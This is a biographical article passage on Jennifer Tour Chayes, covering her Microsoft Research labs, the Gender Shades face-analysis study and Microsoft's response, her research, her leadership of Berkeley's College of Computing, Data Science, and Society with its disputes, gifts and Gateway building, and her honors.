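Chayes let researchers choose their own problems. She told the Microsoft Research Podcast that she hired very smart people in promising areas, "let a thousand flowers bloom", and then gave more support to the projects that looked likely to succeed. She compared her role to a venture capitalist's. She said some of the best projects came from researchers who did not tell her what they were doing for most of a year because it seemed too crazy. She would have excluded these projects if she had limited her labs to ten chosen in advance.

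She also thought that pressure to produce results quickly made research shallower. She kept doing research herself to remember how slow and frustrating it could be.

In hiring, she looked for what she called disciplinary respect. She told ACM ByteCast that physicists like her tend to walk into a room, assume they are smarter than anyone else, and reduce another field's problem to a model that leaves out what matters. She avoided hiring people like that, as well as social scientists who thought the computer scientists understood nothing. She thought it was more important for researchers to understand which questions matter in each other's fields, and why, than to learn each other's technical language. Adam Kalai, one of the first two permanent hires, told Brody that having to explain his work to an economist helped him see which parts were important.

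The business argument extended Myhrvold's idea of research as a portfolio. Microsoft had about a billion customers, so a single good idea could reach an enormous market, and most projects could fail if a few succeeded on that scale. The company also had many people developing products, so a research division that only did the same work would add little. Chayes told Brody that Microsoft's management did not control what her researchers worked on but did want to monitor the results, and her labs told the product divisions about anything useful.

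This argument is sound in principle, but it is hard to tell whether it held in practice. Chayes told the podcast that she had more than justified Microsoft's investment, but a few sentences later she said that she probably did not hear about all the times that projects failed. The overall return can't be calculated without counting those failures, and she gave no figures for what the labs cost or what their successes earned. Most of the published accounts of the labs also come from Microsoft or from people who worked there, who had good reason to talk about the projects that went well.

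### FATE and the 2018 face-analysis study

Hiring social scientists led to work on FATE, or fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computing. Chayes traces it to boyd's group, which she says was thinking about these questions by 2008 to 2010, and says it really grew in New York. All three labs eventually worked on it. She told the podcast in 2018 that bias in data was already profound, and that machine learning would compound it if people optimized their systems without thinking about fairness.

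The best-known result comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), a study by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then a postdoc in the New York lab. They tested commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female. They suspected that overall accuracy figures hid large differences between groups, partly because the standard test collections contained so few people with dark skin. In two collections they checked, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin.

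Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group that the products mislabeled.

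| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate, but it mislabeled about 56 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women and none of the roughly 385 lighter-skinned men. About 70% of its mistakes were on darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the collection.

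Buolamwini and Gebru used South Africa's photographs to test whether worse images from the African parliaments could explain the errors. These photographs were of good quality and included many people of both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's error rate on them was 23.8% for darker-skinned women and zero for everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin color alone caused the errors, since it might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

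Chayes later told ACM ByteCast that the study found that image recognition algorithms "did not recognize Black faces". But the study did not test whether the products could detect a face or identify a person, and it grouped people by skin type instead of race. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that further work was needed to find out whether similar gaps existed in other tasks.

By Chayes's account, her labs were excited by the result and took it to Microsoft's top executives, and product groups then asked the researchers for ways to reduce bias. This fits Microsoft's statement in June 2018 that its face-analysis team had worked with experts on bias and fairness, and had cut error rates by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for women. A ninefold cut would lower the study's error rate for all women from 10.7% to about 1.2%. ID Tech Wire pointed out that the company did not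 disclose what differences remained.

Chayes also said that Microsoft walked away from a big contract with a police department because of the risk of racial bias. The Star's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019) independently supports most of this. It reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had recently rejected a California law enforcement agency's request to put facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Microsoft had concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning disproportionately often, because the system had learned mostly from pictures of white men. However, Smith described rejecting a request, which is not quite the same as giving up a contract, and the report gave no value for the deal.

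The company still sold the technology in some cases. Weiss (2019) reported that it had sold facial recognition to an American prison, which it considered a more contained setting. In June 2020, after Chayes had left, Smith said that Microsoft would not sell it to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* that Amazon had announced a one-year halt the day before, and that IBM had stopped selling the technology the same week. So the study probably influenced Microsoft's decisions in 2018 and 2019, while the 2020 policy was part of a wider change in the industry.

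### Her own research and her departure

Chayes's own contribution to FATE was a selection method that she and her co-workers called "greenlining". Redlining excludes a group indirectly, for example by using zip codes to deny mortgages when the law forbids using race. Greenlining searches the available data for criteria that select candidates who are just as good but more diverse. Her example was admitting students by rank within their own school instead of by test scores. This relies on her assumption that students in rich and poor schools are equally able and differ only in their training.

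She also worked on experiments in networks, where treating one person can affect others. For example, a parent who got a placebo may stay healthy because their child got a flu vaccine, so comparing the two would make the vaccine look useless. She told Bonato that she and her colleagues had methods for drawing correct conclusions in such cases.

Her work on cancer also began with networks. In 2010 her lab was working with the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center to find drug targets in the networks through which genes regulate one another, using algorithms from her research on phase transitions and constraint satisfaction problems. She later turned to immunotherapy, which uses a patient's immune system to attack a tumor. It often fails, and it can cause a fatal autoimmune disease, so doctors need to know in advance whom it will help. Standard machine learning methods are unsuitable because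 a clinical trial might have only 25 or 50 patients but thousands of measurements for each. Her labs worked on this with the charity Stand Up To Cancer, which had raised about $14 million for the project. She told ACM ByteCast that she had turned to biomedicine after an uncle died of brain cancer.

Chayes became interested in climate change at a dinner in Montreal, where she, the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and others from the city's AI community asked what AI could do about it. By her account, the dinner led to a long paper listing around 100 problems for computer scientists to work on with experts in other fields, and to the organization Climate Change AI.

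Universities and other companies had tried to recruit Chayes for many years. She told ACM ByteCast that this applied work made her seriously consider leaving. She saw how many fields could use computing, and felt that universities were not necessarily preparing people to work in this way. She wanted to help build a model for teaching computing, particularly AI and causal inference, alongside other disciplines. She gave this explanation about five years later, when she was already running such a program at Berkeley, and did not mention dissatisfaction with Microsoft.

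## The Berkeley college, her present role and her honors

Chayes moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in January 2020 to lead a division of computing and data science that was little more than a year old. Carol Christ, then Berkeley's chancellor, told the Regents, the university's governing board, that Berkeley had recruited Chayes to build a college (minutes of the UC Regents' *Academic and Student Affairs Committee*, 2023). Much of what became part of that college already existed.

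### What Berkeley had before she came

Berkeley's data science courses were growing fast well before Chayes arrived. Data 100, the more advanced of two courses open to students from any major, grew from 100 students in fall 2016 to 800 two years later, according to Campus Technology's *Berkeley Setting up Division to Build on Data Sciences Momentum* (2018). The faculty approved a data science major in March 2018. That November, Berkeley announced a division to connect departments in engineering, the School of Information, and the College of Letters and Science.

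In August 2019, Women in Academia Report's *Six Women Scholars Who Have Been Appointed Deans at Major Universities* reported that Chayes would run UC Berkeley's new division, then called Data Science and Information, as its first associate provost. She would also be dean of the School of Information, which offers graduate degrees.

Official documents give different dates for when the division became Computing, Data Science, and Society, or CDSS. The UC Office of the President's *Establishment of a College of Computing, Data Science, and Society* (2023), written for the Regents, dates the official name to 2022. Faculty reviewers dated the change to February 2020, a month after Chayes arrived. The reviewers are probably right, because the Regents' papers already used the new name in September 2020.

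Chayes was still dean of the School of Information in June 2021, according to Women in Academia Report's *Berkeley’s Jennifer Tour Chayes Honored by the Association for Computing Machinery* (2021). Eric Meyer became the school's dean on August 1, 2024, as iSchools' *Eric T. Meyer to Lead Berkeley’s School of Information* announced. She probably gave up the post well before then, since the school's dean was already a separate official in the 2023 plan for the college.

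### From division to college

The Regents voted on May 18, 2023 to make the division a college, Berkeley's first in more than 50 years. Colleges at Berkeley can hire their own faculty and award degrees, according to the university's news office in Lake County News' *UC Regents’ vote creates Berkeley’s first college in 50 years*. Until then, the majors in data science, computer science and statistics had belonged to the College of Letters and Science. The university also expected a college to find it easier to start departments and attract large gifts. The extra administration would cost an estimated $519,000 in the first year and $1.2 million by the fifth, or about 1% of what the units already cost to run.

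The new college shared several of its parts with others:

| Position in May 2023 | Units |
|---|---|
| Within the college | Department of Statistics; Data Science Undergraduate Studies; Center for Computational Biology; Berkeley Institute for Data Science; Bakar Institute of Digital Materials for the Planet |
| Shared | Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (with the College of Engineering); Computational Precision Health (with UC San Francisco); D-Lab, a social science data laboratory (with the Social Sciences division) |
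| Affiliated | School of Information |

In April 2023, the department shared with Engineering had the equivalent of 96.8 full-time faculty, out of 124.8 in the whole college. Statistics had 23. Data science, one of Berkeley's largest majors, had no department, so it depended on professors whose posts were in other subjects.

The College of Engineering offers a combined major in electrical engineering and computer science, while the separate Bachelor of Arts in computer science was to move from the College of Letters and Science to the new college.

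### What the faculty objected to

Three committees of the Academic Senate, through which faculty help govern the university, raised concerns about an early version of the plan in 2021. When they reviewed the full proposal, two approved it and the committee on educational policy voted against it, according to the UC Academic Senate's *Minutes of Meeting* (2023). Susan Cochran, who chaired the Senate's council, had to arbitrate.

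One practical worry was that a single department would answer to two deans. The proposal included no detailed agreement on who would control the department's money, hiring and admissions.

The objection to the word "Society" was more fundamental. The university argued that the college would be the first to unite computing and data science with a social mission. But the educational policy committee found that only two of the proposed college's 128 faculty had strong research programs on societal issues, and both were in the School of Information. The school's faculty had written a letter declining to support the plan. In the version that went to the Regents, the school was only an affiliate, so those two were no longer in the college.

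The college's planners replied that the School of Information already showed how to combine computing with the social sciences and humanities, and that they intended to hire a group of researchers on artificial intelligence and inequality. They also said they could not completely foresee how the intellectual changes would develop. One outside reviewer, who otherwise strongly supported the college, was surprised that the data science major required only one course on human contexts and ethics.

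An example in Metropolis' *UC Berkeley's Newest Building Is All About Human Interactions* (2026) shows why this expertise matters. A widely used health care algorithm estimated how sick patients were from how much had been spent on their care. Black patients had received less care than they needed, so the algorithm rated them healthier than they were and missed more than half of those who needed extra help. The fault was using spending to measure health, which someone who studies health care is more likely to notice than someone who only checks the code. Chayes has argued that data science needs contact with medicine, law, public policy and other professions.

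In Cochran (2023), *Review of Proposal for UC Berkeley College of Computing, Data Science*, the council endorsed the college on eight conditions, which Berkeley was to meet by September 30. The conditions included a written agreement with Engineering, a faculty vote in every unit joining the college, and letters of support from Letters and Science. Cochran wrote that the president and Regents could approve the college once the issues were resolved. The Regents voted about six weeks later. The paper prepared for them said the Senate had recommended approval but did not mention the conditions.

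One Regent asked whether other colleges had resisted the plan. Chayes answered that it was meant to expand opportunities for the whole campus and was not a reorganization, though she acknowledged that change was not easy. Christ added that the process had taken seven years and that students and faculty had demanded the college. That would mean the effort began about four years before Chayes arrived. She led it through the formal proposal, which Berkeley first submitted in July 2021, and the reviews that followed.

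### Students, and too few people to teach them

Berkeley had 1,232 data science majors in fall 2022, nearly twice as many as in fall 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Berkeley spreads the gospel of data science with new college* (2023). Data science was the fourth most popular of more than 100 majors. Another 4,291 students, many from fields such as economics, psychology and public health, took the introductory course in 2022–23. The reviewers noted that 48% of data science majors were women, which is high for a technical subject, and that 7% came from underrepresented minorities.

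The Regents' paper projected that the college would graduate more than 1,250 students a year across its three undergraduate majors, while Senate reviewers gave figures from about 1,000 to 1,500. According to Chayes, the college accounted for about a fifth of Berkeley's bachelor's graduates in its first year.

Chayes can take only limited credit for this growth. By September 2020, the data science major had grown by almost 400% in four semesters, most of them before she arrived. The harder problem during her tenure was finding enough people to teach the students.

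According to the college's proposal, Berkeley was already cutting the number of computer science and data science graduates by more than 500 a year, over several years, mainly because it lacked teaching staff. That is at least a third of the college's annual graduates by any of the Senate's estimates. To prevent the cut, the division hoped to raise at least ten gifts of $6 million each for teaching professorships, plus up to $5 million a year for temporary staff. An anonymous reviewer was "astonished" to read this and said solving the problem had to be the college's first priority. Another pointed out that many students already had trouble getting into computer science classes.

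The division had raised money for 14 new faculty positions since 2020, but donors had been more willing to pay for new research fields than for the large classes that most students take. Only three of the positions were teaching posts for the computer science and data science majors. Four were for the Bakar Institute, which uses machine learning to develop new materials, and four were for Computational Precision Health, which applies computing to medical care. Two more were in computer science, and one was for research on artificial intelligence and cancer.

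Berkeley also shared its curriculum free with more than 89 other campuses and posted the assignments, slides and readings online, the Los Angeles Times reported. Howard, Tuskegee, Cornell and the United States Naval Academy were among the universities that had started classes based on it or were about to.

Community colleges were slower to take it up. Only six of California's 116 were teaching the course in 2023, to about 500 students. Eric Van Dusen, who led the effort for Berkeley, said it was not always easy to find instructors willing to learn a new field, and many students lacked the mathematics. But Solomon Russell, who began teaching the course at El Camino College in 2021, said his college could not have started it without Berkeley's materials. His first class used census data to study the jury in a 1965 Alabama case, in which a Black defendant had been sentenced to death. The students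 calculated that an all-white jury was extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

### Gifts

By May 2023 the division had secured $516.7 million in gifts and pledges. Of this, $194.6 million was for research, faculty and graduate fellowships, and nearly all the rest was for a building.

Chayes told the Regents that an anonymous donor had given $50 million for Computational Precision Health on condition that it start with a doctoral program and raise another $1 million for each new student. The program had admitted eight students and raised the required $8 million. Berkeley and UC San Francisco launched it in fall 2021, so unlike the data science major, it began during her tenure.

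Fundraising is one of the clearest achievements of her tenure. The largest gift, $252 million from an anonymous donor, was the largest in Berkeley's history at the time. It had arrived by September 2020, nine months after she did, so others at Berkeley had probably done some of the groundwork. Senate reviewers worried about how much the college would depend on continued gifts, particularly if the economy weakened.

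### The Gateway building

The $252 million was for a building that would bring together units scattered across the campus. Berkeley chose the site of Tolman Hall, which it had demolished because of earthquake risk. The new building also let departments leave other halls that were unsafe in an earthquake, so the campus had a reason besides the college to build it.

The project shrank over time. The UC Office of the President describes the first version in *Data Hub New Academic Building, Berkeley Campus* (2020) and the second in *Working Drawings Funding, Scope, Standby Financing, and Design* (2022). Construction Owners' *UC Berkeley’s New Computing Hub Nears Opening* (2026) gives the final dimensions.

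| Date | Name | Floor area (square feet) | Intended occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Data Hub | 415,000 | 1,850 |
| March 2022 | Gateway | 375,600 | About 1,500 |
| June 2026, as built | Barbara and Gerson Bakar Gateway | 367,270 | More than 1,300 |

The pandemic led planners in 2022 to expect that many people would work partly from home, so they gave meeting rooms as much space as offices and made about 60% of the desks shared. The plans also included lecture halls with 300 and 150 seats, a drone laboratory and a roof terrace.

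The building's final cost is unclear. The UC Office of the President's *Berkeley Campus Project Summaries* put the budget at $520 million, all from gifts. SF YIMBY's *Construction Progress for UC Berkeley’s Gateway Building* later estimated construction at about $550 million, and Tradeline's *University of California, Berkeley Builds Computing and Data Science Hub* (2023) called it a $650 million building. Some of these figures may leave out design or equipment. In December 2022, three months after construction began, a Senate reviewer wrote that the project still needed $255 million. Donors had pledged about $320 million by then, which suggests a total of roughly $575 million.

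The Regents' paper of March 2022 proposed borrowing up to $64.28 million for the design and early site work until donors paid what they had pledged. This carried a risk for the rest of the campus, because Berkeley would have to repay the debt from its own funds if the gifts fell short.

The university said in 2023 that the Gateway would open during the 2025–26 academic year. On June 2, 2026, after classes had ended, Construction Owners reported that the contractor had finished and that the opening was near. The college had moved in by October 8, when Metropolis described the building. The building therefore opened a few months later than announced in 2023, though the 2022 plan had set completion for 2026.

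### Her present role

Chayes was still dean of the UC Berkeley College of Computing, Data Science, and Society in fall 2026. She signed the opening letter of its report on the 2025–26 academic year, which the college published after a university ranking that September, and Metropolis called her the dean in October. She is also a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences, mathematics, statistics, and information, according to her biography at CITRIS, a University of California research institute.

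The college has added to its research since 2023. Its report lists ten departments, programs and institutes, including a center on health care markets, an institute for computational biomedicine, and the Schmidt Center for Data Science and Environment, but not the School of Information. In her letter, Chayes emphasized artificial intelligence more than the 2023 plan had. She wrote that the college was contributing to core AI research and to keeping AI safe and aligned with human values.

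In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Chayes to help lead a California working group on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Dean Jennifer Tour Chayes*, a profile on the unofficial site California Compute, credits her with co-writing the framework behind SB 53, the state's law on such models.

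### Honors

Chayes's earlier honors were mostly for mathematics and teaching, including a Distinguished Teaching Award at UCLA. Later awards also recognized the institutions she had built and her efforts to bring more people into computing. Women in Academia Report gave the reasons for her award from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society. The Center for Minorities and People with Disabilities in IT (CMD-IT) announced her most recent award in *Jennifer Tour Chayes Receives 2025 Richard A. Tapia Achievement Award* (2025).

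| Year | Honor | Awarding body | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Women of Vision award | Anita Borg Institute | Leadership, the category of the award |
| 2015 | John von Neumann Lecture | Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics | Contributions to applied mathematics and their communication, the lecture's general criterion |
| 2019 | Election as a member | National Academy of Sciences | Achievement in original research, the academy's general criterion |
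| 2021 (announced) | Distinguished Service Award | ACM | Leadership, mentorship and dedication to diversity in a career of research, teaching and institution building |
| 2025 | Richard A. Tapia Achievement Award | Center for Minorities and People with Disabilities in IT | Scientific scholarship, civic science and diversifying computing |
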